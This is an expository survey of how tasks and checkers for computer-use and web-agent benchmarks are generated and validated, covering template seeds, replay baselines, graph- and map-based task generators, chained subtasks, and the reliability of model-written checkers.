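A single template can produce millions of tasks. *Learning to Navigate the Web* (2019) calculates that one flight-booking page allows more than 14 million instructions, each with a different combination of airports and date, though the agent fills in the same form for all of them.

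Sometimes, however, changing a template's values makes the task much harder. One AndroidWorld template asks the agent to record an expense in a given category. Some categories are visible without scrolling, but the agent has to scroll sideways to find "Food", and it consistently failed to do so. Another template asks the agent to edit a note, which can mean adding a line at the top or replacing the whole text.

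Rawles and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo 20 times on each of five task templates. With one fixed seed, it failed every time at both adding an expense and editing a note. With varying seeds, it often succeeded at both. A benchmark with only one version of each task would have wrongly suggested that the agent lacked these skills.

The agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on all 116 templates with three different seeds. This is weaker evidence, because a score near 29% on 116 tasks has a standard error of about four points.

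Variation also makes it harder to succeed from memory. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded a leading model's successful attempts and wrote a small script that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen:

| Benchmark | Model's own score | Replay script's score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
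| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

Replay works on OSWorld because each task always starts from the same state. If a model completes a task with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ attempts include at least one success to record is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing a usable recording within ten attempts. No real agent works like this script, but the result shows that an agent could get a high OSWorld score by memorising actions.

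The researchers built the DigiWorld benchmark and its 15 mobile apps themselves. Its 387 task templates produce about 4,300 instances, and each instance can run with about ten sets of account data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. A replay script succeeded only on simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

Random combinations can produce bad tasks, such as sending $200 from an account that holds $50. D'Oro and colleagues therefore run three checks before testing any agent. The first makes sure that every person or record a task mentions exists in the account data. The second tests conditions such as a sufficient balance. The third runs the checker on the initial state and removes any task that already passes.

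About 3.2 million combinations remain after the checks. Multiplying the rounded figures gives 4.3 million, so the checks may have removed about a quarter. A person could not review that many, but someone had to write the conditions that the program tests. The researchers judge that AndroidWorld and MiniWoB++ vary only the task's values and lack automatic checks this thorough.

The 3.2 million combinations come from only 387 kinds of task, and as with WorkArena, extra instances do not make up for having few templates. D'Oro and colleagues ran simulations to see how often a 95% error range would contain an agent's true score. The range contained it only 56% of the time when the calculation allowed for differences between themes, data and repeated runs but ignored differences between templates, and 95% of the time when it included templates too.

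### Taking the checker from the website

The websites themselves can supply part of the checker. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MiniWeb, which has 65 synthetic websites and 369 human-written tasks. The team divided web use into 37 small interactions, such as setting a slider, uploading a file or signing a form, and labelled every step of every task with one of them.

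A coding agent built the websites from specifications that people wrote. This took six annotators, working eight hours a week, about a month, or roughly three hours per site, not counting the researchers' time. Environments may be getting much less laborious to build. The annotators then spent three months writing the tasks, or about 1.7 hours per task if they kept the same hours. The first author also reviewed every task.

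MiniWeb's servers log every request the browser sends. In one task, the agent must search a map for coffee, set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open a certain café. The checker looks in the log for a search with that rating. One agent failed because it opened the right café without setting the rating, though a checker that looked only at the final page would have passed it.

These checkers take the expected values as parameters, so the same code can check a rating of 3.5 on a different site. They were correct in 98.9% of 549 test cases, which included complete human demonstrations, demonstrations without the last required step, and attempts in which nothing happened. On 120 real attempts by agents, their results matched a human reviewer's 88.9% of the time. The second figure is more informative because real agents fail in less obvious ways.

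The team also built a generator, MiniWebGen, which makes short tasks that each practise one interaction:

1. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, finds the controls on each site and records the request that each one sends.
2. The generator picks a site, a control, a value and a starting state.
3. A language model writes the instruction. It never writes the check, which is either the recorded request or a change in the site's data that two trial runs both produced.
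4. A language model writes a script that does the task with mouse and keyboard. It can read the page's code and a guide based on human demonstrations.
5. The generator keeps the task only if the check fails at the start and passes at the end.

The last step shows that every kept task is possible, but it can't show that the instruction is clear, because the script's author had help that an agent would not have. The generator produced 3,128 recorded tasks for about $0.04 each, or $125 in total.

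These tasks are more varied than those in older benchmarks, at least in the interactions they require. Pham-Dinh and colleagues measured this by calculating the effective number of interactions,

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of interaction $i$ in the dataset. If a dataset used 36 interactions equally often, the result would be 36. The generated tasks scored 32.8. Four older benchmarks scored between 3.4 and 9.6, with WebShop the lowest and WebArena the highest. Part of this advantage comes from the team's own choice to include interactions that the older benchmarks lacked. But the generated tasks still score 23.1 when the comparison covers only the 25 interactions that at least one of the older benchmarks uses.

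The generated tasks had more varied interactions, but they were not a substitute for longer tasks. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the generated tasks and tested it on websites it had not seen. Its success rate rose from 55.3% to 80.3% on 103 new generated tasks, but only from 38.7% to 39.2% on 62 longer, human-written tasks for the same websites. A benchmark made only of generated tasks would not have shown how little the model improved on longer ones.

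The trained model often stopped after one interaction, as it had in training. When an untrained copy of the model divided each task into steps and the trained model carried them out, the score on the human-written tasks was 58.1%. When an untrained model carried out the steps instead, the score was 45.2%. So the generated tasks had taught useful skills, but had not tested whether the model could combine them. Pham-Dinh and colleagues conclude that their generator "does not replace broader human-authored evaluation".

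### How Graph2Eval turns a website into tasks

MiniWebGen has privileged access to websites that its own makers built. Graph2Eval, from Chen and colleagues, works on public websites and builds its tasks from a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by connections (edges). A library catalogue makes a convenient example:

1. **Crawl the pages.** A crawler saves each page's structure and a screenshot. A language model rejects pages that contain private or harmful material.
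2. **Build the graph.** Each search box, button, link, form and heading becomes a node. An edge records how two nodes are related. For example, a link leads to a page, or a button submits a form.
3. **Pick a seed.** Here a seed is an element that could start a task, such as the catalogue's search box. It has nothing to do with the random seeds in AndroidWorld.
4. **Collect its neighbours.** The program gathers the relevant nodes within $k$ steps of the seed. These might include the submit button, a filter for publication date and the list of results.
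5. **Match a path pattern.** A pattern is a sequence of node types that makes sense as a task. If the program finds a search box, a button and results, it can use "search, then open a result". If there is also a filter, it can use "search, filter, then open a result".
6. **Write the task.** GPT-4o receives the selected nodes, the path and the screenshot, and writes an instruction.
7. **Filter the tasks.** The program checks whether the path is reachable, gives the task a quality score and compares it with other tasks.

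The patterns can include optional or repeated steps, so one pattern can match pages with slightly different layouts. The program first looks for patterns that involve real data, such as products or orders. If none fits, it tries common elements such as search boxes and menus, and finally basic interactions such as clicking a button.

To keep the set varied, the last step uses a method called maximal marginal relevance. In its usual form, it repeatedly adds the task $t$ with the highest value of

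$$\lambda\,q(t) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\text{sim}(t,s)$$

where $q(t)$ is the quality score, $S$ is the set of tasks chosen so far, and $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two tasks are. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between quality and novelty. The method can only choose among tasks that the earlier steps produced, so it can't add a kind of task that has no pattern.

### What Graph2Eval produced

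Graph2Eval's released set has 1,319 tasks, but 1,002 are questions about documents, mostly AI papers. The other 317 are web tasks on eight websites. Generating a web task took 95.51 seconds on average, so all 317 would take about eight and a half hours. An OSWorld task took nearly five hours of human work, but that included writing a checker, whereas Graph2Eval uses a model to judge web tasks.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the graph helps by having GPT-4o generate tasks from the same pages without it. Each method produced 500 document tasks and 500 web tasks. Two human annotators judged whether each task was consistent with its source material and whether it was solvable:

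| Measure | Tasks | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the source | Documents | 74% | 95% |
| Consistent with the source | Web | 62% | 78% |
| Solvable | Documents | 73% | 93% |
| Solvable | Web | 60% | 72% |

The paper reports average gains of 20% in consistency and 17% in solvability over another automatic method. Averaging the rows of the table gives slightly smaller gains of 18.5 and 16 percentage points. These gains don't show that the tasks are as good as hand-written ones.

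Solvability improved least for web tasks, 28% of which were still unsolvable. This is close to the 32% of GAIA's drafts that were invalid before repairs. If Graph2Eval's released web tasks are like those in the test, about 90 of the 317 are unsolvable.

Errors in the graph may be one cause. In a manual check of 100 pairs of nodes, 88% of the connections were correct. If errors are independent, a path with two connections is entirely correct 77% of the time, and a path with three 68% of the time. Longer tasks would then be less reliable, as GAIA's harder questions are.

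The web tasks are also less varied than their number suggests. More than half of them come from two sites, The Guardian and Open Library. The paper's success rates for each type of task imply that 194 of the 317 are search tasks and only one involves a pop-up notification.

One example from the paper starts on the home page of Wired magazine. The instruction begins "Search and filter information", but then tells the agent to click on "CULTURE" and on an article with a given title. The task takes two clicks, both spelled out in the instruction, and requires no searching or filtering. Someone would also have to update the task once the article dropped off the Culture page.

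The best agent in the paper, Agent S 2.5 running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, reportedly scores 69.2% on the web tasks, but its results for the separate task types add up to 61.2%. The same calculation reproduces the reported total for nine of the 12 agents, so the 69.2% is probably an error. If only 72% of the tasks are solvable, an agent that scores 61.2% already completes most of the solvable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash came out in 2025, so stronger models may have little room to improve on this set.

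### How GTA builds questions from two pages

*GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a map of each website, but uses it to choose pages rather than to match path patterns. Its crawler follows links from the home page and saves each page's content and the shortest route to it from the home page.

The program then converts a description of each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that pages on related subjects have similar numbers. It picks one page, finds similar pages and chooses one at random. GPT-5.1 receives both pages, writes a question that requires information from each, and provides the answer.

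For example, one question asks for the total price of two pairs of football boots sold by Under Armour and which pair has the higher customer rating. One pair costs $110 and is rated 4.5, and the other costs $130 and is rated 4.7, so the answer is $240 and the second pair. Answering the question requires both product pages, and nobody has to write a separate checker because responses can be compared with the known answer.

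Each question has to pass four automatic checks:

- It must not be two unrelated questions joined by "and".
- A language model that sees only the two source pages must confirm the answer.
- The question must have one clear meaning. "When did the team last win a championship?" fails because it doesn't name the team.
- The map must contain a route to the pages with the evidence.

The researchers used more than 50 websites to generate 5,000 tasks that each stay within one site and 600 that combine information from two health or finance sites. Describing about 2,000 pages and writing 100 tasks cost around $10, or $0.10 per task. Further tasks on the same pages cost less because the map already exists.

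### How good are GTA's tasks?

People reviewed 100 of GTA's tasks with both source pages in front of them and found that 87% of the answers were correct (95% confidence interval about 79% to 92%). If that rate holds for all 5,600 tasks, more than 700 would have a wrong answer, and a perfect agent would score about 87%. People who attempted the tasks scored 85%, so many of their apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark's answers.

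Most of the tasks require more than a quick search. A language model that read only the snippets in Google results answered 14% of them. It did much better on information-seeking tasks from two earlier generators. It answered 95% of those from AgentTrek, where a language model writes tasks from tutorials, and 100% of those from NNetNav, where a language model writes tasks from its own browsing.

GTA's tasks also cover more of each website. On the three sites compared, they involved 77% to 81% of the main sections, while tasks from three earlier datasets involved 11% to 24%. Choosing pages from a complete map probably helps, since an agent that explores freely tends to return to obvious pages. Coverage also depends on the number of tasks per site, so the map may not explain the whole difference.

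Three annotators also rated 20 tasks from each of three datasets on a scale from 1 to 3. GTA scored highest for complexity, at 2.35, and lowest for realism, at 1.53. The samples were small and the annotators often disagreed, but the examples suggest why realism was low. One question is whether the baseball player Derek Hill or Caleb Ferguson has more career strikeouts. Hill is an outfielder and Ferguson is a pitcher, so the question compares how often Hill struck out with how often Ferguson struck out opposing batters. The generator can produce this question because both players' pages contain a number labelled "strikeouts", but few baseball fans would be interested in the answer.

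Huang and colleagues tested two agents, Browser Use and AgentOccam, both running on GPT-4o. They often scored below 20–30% on the tasks within one site. On tasks that combined two sites, Browser Use scored as follows:

| Websites | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic and WebMD | 12.5% |
| CDC and WebMD | 8.2% |
| Drugs.com and CVS Health | 4.2% |

The paper concludes that working across sites is harder. That may be true on average, but Browser Use also scored 8.2% on tasks within the CDC's website and 6.0% on tasks within the National Institutes of Health's. In 90 of 100 sampled failures, the agent did not reach all the pages it needed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do much better.

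GTA's answers can go out of date, because the price of the boots may change the day after the crawl. Huang and colleagues suggest that users generate new tasks from the current site whenever they want to run a test. This avoids repairing old tasks and makes answers less likely to leak. However, two agents tested a month apart would face different questions, so comparing them would require rerunning the first agent on the new tasks.

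### What people still write

All these methods reduce the human work needed for an extra instance, but a new kind of task can still take a lot of work. Suppose a template takes ten hours to write and test, about twice as long as an OSWorld task, and produces 100 instances. That averages six minutes of human work per instance, but the next template takes another ten hours.

When tasks are generated from maps of websites, a pattern such as "search, filter, then open a result" can apply to any site with those features, so someone who adds a website does not need to write a new pattern. A task that fits no existing pattern, such as comparing the refund policies of two shops, still needs a new one. GTA could generate that comparison without a pattern if its program happened to pair the two pages.

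| Method | What people write | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Each template, with its setup and checker | Tasks in apps that need a login or keep their data online |
| DigiWorld | The apps, templates and rules for valid combinations | Tasks outside its 15 apps, including all desktop work |
| MiniWebGen | The list of interactions, the site specifications and the demonstrations | Long tasks, and questions that the agent must answer |
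| Graph2Eval | The site list, the node and edge types, and the path patterns | Payments, tasks with private data, and anything that fits no pattern |
| GTA | The site list, the prompts and the rules for the checks | Logins, forms, purchases, and requests without a definite answer |

GTA's restrictions are similar to GAIA's. Automatic generation has made questions with definite answers much easier to produce, but it has not widened the range of work those questions cover.

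None of the five methods generates desktop tasks like OSWorld's, although Chen and colleagues include OSWorld among the benchmarks they criticize for relying on human-written tasks. A crawler can follow the links on a website and copy facts from its pages. Software could also map the menus of a spreadsheet program, but the map would not show what a user wants the finished spreadsheet to contain, so a person or a language model would have to supply that goal.

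## How can language models propose and chain tasks?

A language model can generate goals that no template or website map contains. But with little information about the environment, it may propose impossible tasks. It may also be unable to complete its own hardest proposals, which leaves no proof that they can be done.

Many methods address the first problem by letting a model explore before it proposes tasks. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025), an agent first explores an app without a specific goal. A second model then reads the observations and proposes tasks that use one feature, combine several features or look up stored information. A common solution to the second problem is to build a long task from short ones that an agent has already completed.

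### How AgentSynth builds a task

AgentSynth, from Jingxu Xie and colleagues, uses OSWorld's virtual machine and gives language models six jobs:

1. A proposer receives a screenshot of the desktop and a persona, which is a short description of an imaginary user. It suggests something that this person might do in a few actions, without logging in or sending email.
2. An executor attempts the subtask in at most ten steps. GPT-4.1 decides what to do next, and a model trained for computer use works out where to click.
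3. A verifier lists the subtask's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and decides whether the executor succeeded.
4. If the executor got only part of the way, a reviser rewrites the subtask to describe what it did complete.
5. A follow-up proposer sees the finished subtasks, the current screen and any proposals that failed, and suggests what to do next. Jobs 2 to 4 then repeat.
6. A summariser merges the finished subtasks into one instruction.

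Merging the first $n$ subtasks, up to six, gives a task at level $n$. In one example, the persona is a senior at Kentucky Wesleyan College, and the first three subtasks are:

| Subtask | What the executor did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Searched in Chrome for the college's 2024 academic calendar |
| 2 | Found the commencement date on it |
| 3 | Opened the Calendar application |

The merged instruction tells the agent to search for the academic calendar, find the date, and open the Calendar application "to view or record the commencement date". The executor got these steps one at a time, with the right page already open, but an agent taking the test gets only the merged instruction and has to work out the steps itself.

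Merging also changed the task slightly. The executor only opened the Calendar application and did not view or record a date, but a judge could reasonably fail an agent that did the same. The six-subtask version is clearer because it specifies an event called "Graduation Day" with a note and a reminder.

Some chains also repeat subtasks. In an example about a whistleblower, three of the six subtasks involve writing the same text file, so the level 6 task requires little more than the level 4 task. Reviewers still judged that the subtasks followed logically from one another in 90% of 100 sampled tasks.

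### Why the whole is harder than its parts

Xie and colleagues call the principle behind this method information asymmetry. The generator solves a series of easy problems and has the result of each before it chooses the next, whereas the tested agent is given the whole problem at once.

To test whether this helps, they also had the model write long tasks in a single instruction. They kept only the tasks that the executor could complete, then tested GPT-5.1 on them using Agent S3, software that adds planning and self-checking.

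| Method | Length | Generator succeeded | Tested agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | 5–10 actions | 64% | 60% |
| Single instruction | 10–20 actions | 33% | 51% |
| Single instruction | 20–30 actions | 11% | 48% |
| AgentSynth, level 1 | About 5 steps | 65% | 62% |
| AgentSynth, level 3 | About 23 steps | 57% | 20% |
| AgentSynth, level 6 | About 45 steps | 52% | 14% |

When each task was a single instruction, the generator had to discard most of the hard tasks because its own executor failed them. The few it kept were fairly easy for the tested agent too. AgentSynth kept more than half of its longest chains, and these were much harder for the tested agent.

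However, the 52% and 14% at level 6 measure success at different things. The generator can replace a failed proposal with a simpler one, or redefine the subtask as whatever the executor managed to do, while the tested agent has a fixed goal. Some of the added difficulty may also come from unclear merged instructions, like the one about viewing or recording a date.

The generator doesn't need to be a particular model. When GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-4.1 as the generator, the tested agent's score at level 6 stayed between 12% and 16%. GPT-5.1 also had no visible advantage on tasks it had generated.

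### Do longer chains test planning?

To see how hard its 6,000 tasks are, AgentSynth tested four models from 2025 on 50 tasks at each difficulty level, without extra planning software. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, completed nine of the level 1 tasks (18%) and two of the level 6 tasks (4%). GPT-4.1 completed none beyond level 3. People completed 70% of a sample of 20 level 6 tasks.

The fall could mean that long tasks require planning that the models cannot do. But scores would also fall if the models made the same kinds of error at the same rate and simply had more chances to make them. If an agent completes each subtask with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes a chain of $k$ with probability

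$$p^k$$

An extra planning difficulty should push scores below this. The later results for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, give a better test than o4-mini's because they are further from zero:

| Subtasks | Observed | $0.62^k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 32% | 38% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% |
| 4 | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | 16% | 9% |
| 6 | 14% | 6% |

Each observed score has a standard error of 5 to 7 points, so the small shortfalls at levels 2 and 3 could be due to chance. At levels 4 to 6, the agent did better than the formula predicts. Compounding errors are therefore enough to explain the fall.

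This doesn't rule out a planning difficulty, because some chains are harder than others. Suppose the agent's success rate per subtask is 90% on half of the chains and 34% on the other half. The average is still 62%, but the agent would complete 27% of the six-subtask chains if planning added no difficulty, so 14% would look low. A cleaner test would be to give the same agent the same chain twice, once as separate subtasks and once as a merged instruction.

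Agents often clicked in the wrong place after identifying the right button, misread screenshots, or repeated an action that had already failed. Most of the failures the team describes were not failures to make a plan.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, offer a more precise way to ask whether a long task is more than a pile of short ones. They studied tasks in a terminal, where an agent types commands, and separate a task's work from its depth. Work is the number of operations needed when the state of the machine is known. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before it can choose the next command:

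$$D^* = \min_{\pi} \max_{e} n_{\pi}(e)$$

Here $\pi$ is a strategy, $e$ is any starting state the agent cannot rule out from the instruction, and $n_\pi(e)$ is the number of turns the strategy takes from $e$. Creating 50 folders with known names is a lot of work but has a depth of one, since a single script can do it.

To estimate each task's depth, the team told agents their limit was 1, 2, 3, 5 or more turns, and recorded the smallest limit at which one of two models passed. Among the machine-generated tasks that the models solved, 94% needed no more than three turns, so the generators had mostly added work rather than depth.

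Desktop agents can't usually combine dozens of clicks into one script, so the 94% does not apply to AgentSynth. But AgentSynth's examples differ in depth, meaning how much the agent must find out along the way. In one example, the agent can't create the graduation event until it has read the date on the college's website. In another, it writes several small Python functions whose contents are all in the instruction. AgentSynth's rules may encourage tasks like the second, because the summariser must include all the numbers and information that the subtasks used.

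Other generators try to guarantee the links between steps. *SynthTools* (2025) applies AgentSynth's approach to agents that call software tools, and builds chains whose later steps may depend on earlier outputs. *WEFT* (2026) also composes tasks for tool-using agents, but uses a program to check that every input comes from the initial state or an earlier step. This check doesn't guarantee depth, since a script can often pass a result along without the agent reading it.

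Huang, Hua and colleagues use a generator that carries out each segment of a task in real software before writing it down. Each segment must include a step where the usual method fails, and the next segment must use a result that exists only once the agent has dealt with that failure. None of six current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed half of the 105 tasks.

### Building a question outwards from its answer

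*TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) generates questions like GAIA's, each with a short answer. It starts with "atomic tasks", which an agent can solve with a single tool, such as a PDF reader. A language model reads a document, picks out a possible answer and writes a question about the document that has that answer. For example, it might pick the total revenue from a company's annual report and ask what total revenue the report gives for that year.

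The program then makes the question harder in one of two ways. A width extension joins two questions, such as one about a company's earnings per share and one about its price-to-earnings ratio. A depth extension replaces a name in the question with a description that the agent has to identify first:

1. The original question asks who directed *Interstellar*. The answer is Christopher Nolan.
2. A search agent finds a fact that points to the film, and the model turns it into a second question: which science fiction film came out on 7 November 2014?
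3. The merged question asks who directed the science fiction film released on 7 November 2014. The answer is still Christopher Nolan.

The program can repeat the replacement to make a longer chain. Because it works backwards from a known answer, it can produce questions that its own agent could not solve from the start.

The example also shows how an extension can go wrong by allowing more than one correct answer. *Big Hero 6*, an animated film about a boy and a robot, opened in American cinemas on the same day, so someone who counts it as science fiction could correctly give it as the answer too. People who reviewed 60 atomic tasks found that about one in six did not have a unique answer, even before any extension.

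For atomic tasks, the program runs an agent with tools and a language model without them, and keeps the question only if the agent finds the answer and the model does not. For extensions, language models check only that the replacement is logical and that the answer has not become easy to guess, and no agent attempts the new question. This is faster, but it relies on the models to detect problems like the second film.

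At first, 54.9% of the atomic tasks passed the checks, and 41.0% of attempts to extend a task succeeded. Adding examples of successful tasks to the prompts raised these figures to 68.1% and 51.2%. The finished dataset has about 41,000 tasks.

### Giving a model the human authors' rules

The people who wrote WebArena's tasks followed written guidelines. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) adapted these guidelines for a language model and used it to generate tasks on WebArena's six sites.

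Under the guidelines, goals should take several actions, so posting a greeting on a science forum is acceptable but clicking the link to the forum is not. The guidelines discourage common tasks such as creating an account, unless the author adds an unusual condition, such as matching the account to one on another site. They also require the author to write each task as a template with blanks. People had therefore already set the criteria for a good task, even though they didn't write the new tasks themselves.

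The team created 250 personas and had a model explore each of the six sites as each persona. The model made two tasks from each of the 1,500 explorations and wrote a hint for each task about what success would look like, for example that the user's comment should be visible on the page. Gemini 3 Pro attempted the tasks without the hints, and a judge that could see the hints accepted 2,322 of the 3,000 attempts.

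When the team removed the hints, 632 of the judge's 2,968 verdicts changed (21.3%). 144 changed from success to failure, so the other 488 must have changed from failure to success. The hints therefore mostly made the judge stricter. The paper describes the 144 as false successes that the hints had caught, but that description fits the 488 better. The team has not compared the judge with human reviewers, so it is unclear how many of the changed verdicts were correct with the hints.

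Exploring the site first doesn't guarantee a sensible task. On a copy of OpenStreetMap, one proposed task is to get directions from a car park to the "top-rated" street art gallery. OpenStreetMap doesn't collect visitors' ratings, so the agent can't tell which gallery is meant.

Training on the accepted attempts still improved a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its score rose from 31.0% to 41.5% on 381 of WebArena's human-written tasks, and from 33.3% to 51.5% on WorkArena, whose business software it had not seen in training. Extra data from the same six sites helped less and less, and the last 892 attempts added only 1.3 points.

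### Proposing tasks for 150,000 websites

Lù and Reddy generated many tasks for a few sites. *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) describes InSTA, a system that proposes one task for each of about 150,000 live websites, compared with the 137 websites Mind2Web covers.

The team took the million highest-ranked sites in a public crawl of the web, where the ranking is based on how other sites link to them. Given only each site's address, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, either proposed a realistic task or rejected the site as unsuitable, for example because of harmful content. This step took 14 hours on 16 graphics processors. An agent running on the same model then attempted the tasks, and the model judged the results.

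| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Websites considered | 1,000,000 |
| Sites accepted, with one task each | About 150,000 |
| Attempts that the judge was certain had succeeded | About 25,000 |
| Attempts with at least three actions and no errors, CAPTCHAs or blocks | 7,463 |

About 5% of the proposed tasks led to a usable demonstration. Xie and colleagues put InSTA's cost at $0.27 per attempt, which comes to about $5.40 per usable demonstration.

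The first filter was stricter than necessary. In a test on 100 sites, Llama rejected all 50 unsuitable ones, but also about 15 of the 50 suitable ones. If its error rate was the same on the full million sites, it rejected about 30% of the suitable ones.

The team also asked people to attempt tasks on 100 other sites. The participants could complete 89% of the tasks that Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed, 75% of Llama's and 54% of those that human annotators wrote. The abstract gives the 89% figure, but Llama generated the 150,000 tasks, so around 37,000 of them may be impossible.

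The 54% figure is a good reason to be wary of asking people to write tasks for websites they don't know. On less popular sites, only 40% of the human-written tasks were feasible, compared with more than 80% of those from language models. The figure is much weaker evidence against tasks that people write carefully. Each OSWorld task took hours of work, and people who hadn't written it tried it before release.

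InSTA's single-site tasks are also fairly simple. When Xie and colleagues used AgentSynth's method to chain tasks in InSTA's environment, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 40% on the ordinary tasks to 12.9% on the chained ones.

### Training tasks and test tasks

Much of this work aims to train agents rather than measure them. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, for instance, argues that a fixed set of human-written instructions limits the skills an agent can learn. That resembles Chen and colleagues' complaint about benchmarks, but training tasks and test tasks have to meet different standards:

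| Issue | Training | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible task | Wastes some attempts | Gives every agent an undeserved zero |
| A wrong verdict | Adds a bad example | Changes a score, perhaps for one agent more than another |
| Difficulty | The agent should succeed some of the time | The tasks should separate the best agents |
| Choice of tasks | Anything that teaches a useful skill | A fair sample of the work that the score represents |
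| Changing the tasks | Harmless | Makes old and new scores hard to compare |
| Earlier exposure | The whole point | Contamination |

Lù and Reddy's results show that training can tolerate many failed attempts. Their small model scored 31.0% on WebArena before training and 41.5% after training only on attempts that the judge accepted. A copy trained on nearly all the attempts, including the 23% that the judge rejected, scored 37.0%, so it kept more than half of the gain. But a benchmark that gave credit for the same failures would be of little use for comparing good agents.

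InSTA's filtering is also reasonable for training but would produce a poor benchmark. All 7,463 demonstrations come from tasks that the judge rated as completed by Llama, so a test made from them would leave out nearly everything too hard for a 2024 model. The other 125,000 tasks include the harder ones, but nobody knows which are hard and which are impossible.

A task can equally be too hard for training. Some forms of reinforcement learning have an agent attempt the same task several times and then favour the attempts that went better. This teaches it nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. With $g$ independent attempts and a success rate of $p$, the chance of a mixed result is

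$$1 - p^g - (1-p)^g$$

With eight attempts, this probability is 99% for a task the agent completes half the time, but only 28% for one it completes 4% of the time. Most of AgentSynth's level 6 tasks would therefore have been inefficient for training o4-mini in this way, though they were hard enough to measure improvement in later models.

Training on generated tasks also raises the question of what to test the agent on. Trabucco and colleagues held back 500 of InSTA's demonstrations as a test set. Adding InSTA's data to all of Mind2Web's human demonstrations more than doubled a model's score on this set, but made little difference on Mind2Web's own test. The gain on InSTA's test may mean that the model handles unfamiliar websites better, as the team concludes, but it may also be partly because the model learned the habits of Llama, which produced both the training data and the test.

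TaskCraft's main test was more independent because it used GAIA, whose questions were written by people. A model trained on 7,500 of TaskCraft's tasks scored 60.2% on a set of GAIA questions, while one trained on 7,500 older questions that also require several facts scored 42.7%. Some of the gain could come from tuning to GAIA's style, since TaskCraft's questions resemble GAIA's. But the model also improved from 12.6% to 20.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of quite different questions that experts wrote by hand.

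## How do we know that a generated task is solvable and graded correctly?

A language model can write an instruction in seconds. To turn it into a test, someone also has to show that an agent can do the task from the initial state, and that the checker accepts correct results and rejects incorrect ones. These are separate problems. For example, a checker for OSWorld's battery task is easy to write, but the task is impossible.

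Generators rely on four kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A program computes the checker from values it put into the task | The instruction and the checker match | Impossible combinations of values, and bugs that affect every instance |
| An agent has completed the task once | At least one solution exists | Other correct solutions, and unclear instructions |
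| A coding agent writes a checker | The final state passes specific tests | Requirements and solutions that the coding agent did not think of |
| A model judges each attempt | The attempt looked successful | Errors that the screenshots don't show |

The order is only approximate, because a successful run is evidence that the task is solvable, while the other three are mainly about grading. A well-designed generator combines several of the four.

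### Checkers computed from known values

*VeriWorld* (2026) tests spatial reasoning in simulated 3D environments. A program generates each task from a seed, and a fixed Python script checks whether the agent has reached the goal. Some tasks are solvable by construction. In BoxFold, for example, the agent starts with an unfolded cube, so a solution always exists. MovingShooter has the same kind of checker but no separate proof that each instance has a solution.

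This method works only if the designer can express the goal as values. A program can check whether a text message went to the right number, but the instruction "make this slide look more professional" doesn't specify a value to check.

### A recorded successful run

*HERA* (2026), which studies when agents should decline a task, has a separate solver attempt each generated task. The solver gets only the instruction, the tool descriptions and the results of its own actions. If it succeeds, the system replays the recorded actions from the initial state to confirm that they work again.

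A model writes the checking rules before the solver starts, because rules written afterward might require choices that the solver happened to make. For example, if the user asked for an image and the solver saved a PNG, a checker based on that run might reject a JPEG. The system also tests the checker on incorrect and incomplete results.

A run proves that a task is solvable only if the run succeeded, so a generator needs a judge to check whether it did. Suppose a generator can complete 10% of its proposed tasks, and its judge recognises every success but also passes 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 proposals, the generator keeps 100 with a real solution and 45 without one. Nearly a third of the kept tasks then have no valid evidence that they are solvable, though some may be.

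### Checkers written by coding agents

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models write checkers. Each model received the instruction and environment for 222 tasks. The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden test cases, which included alternative correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and attempts to fool the checker.

The models' checkers rejected 79% to 96% of incorrect solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of correct ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, accepting 67.4% of correct solutions and rejecting 94.6% of incorrect ones. On average, the checkers accepted 79% of correct solutions on tasks that require specific tool calls, but only 28% on tasks that depend on the agent's interactions or the final state of the environment. OSWorld's tasks are closer to the second kind.

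Most of the wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution they were given. In one customer-service task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine correct test solutions included the lookup, so the checker rejected them all. The model had tested its checker on a solution without the lookup, and had used up its allotted test runs before confirming that any correct solution passed.

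A task whose checker rejects every solution, even a correct one, would look very hard, because every agent would fail it. Running the checker on one known solution would expose the fault, so a recorded run of that solution is useful even when a separate checker does the grading.

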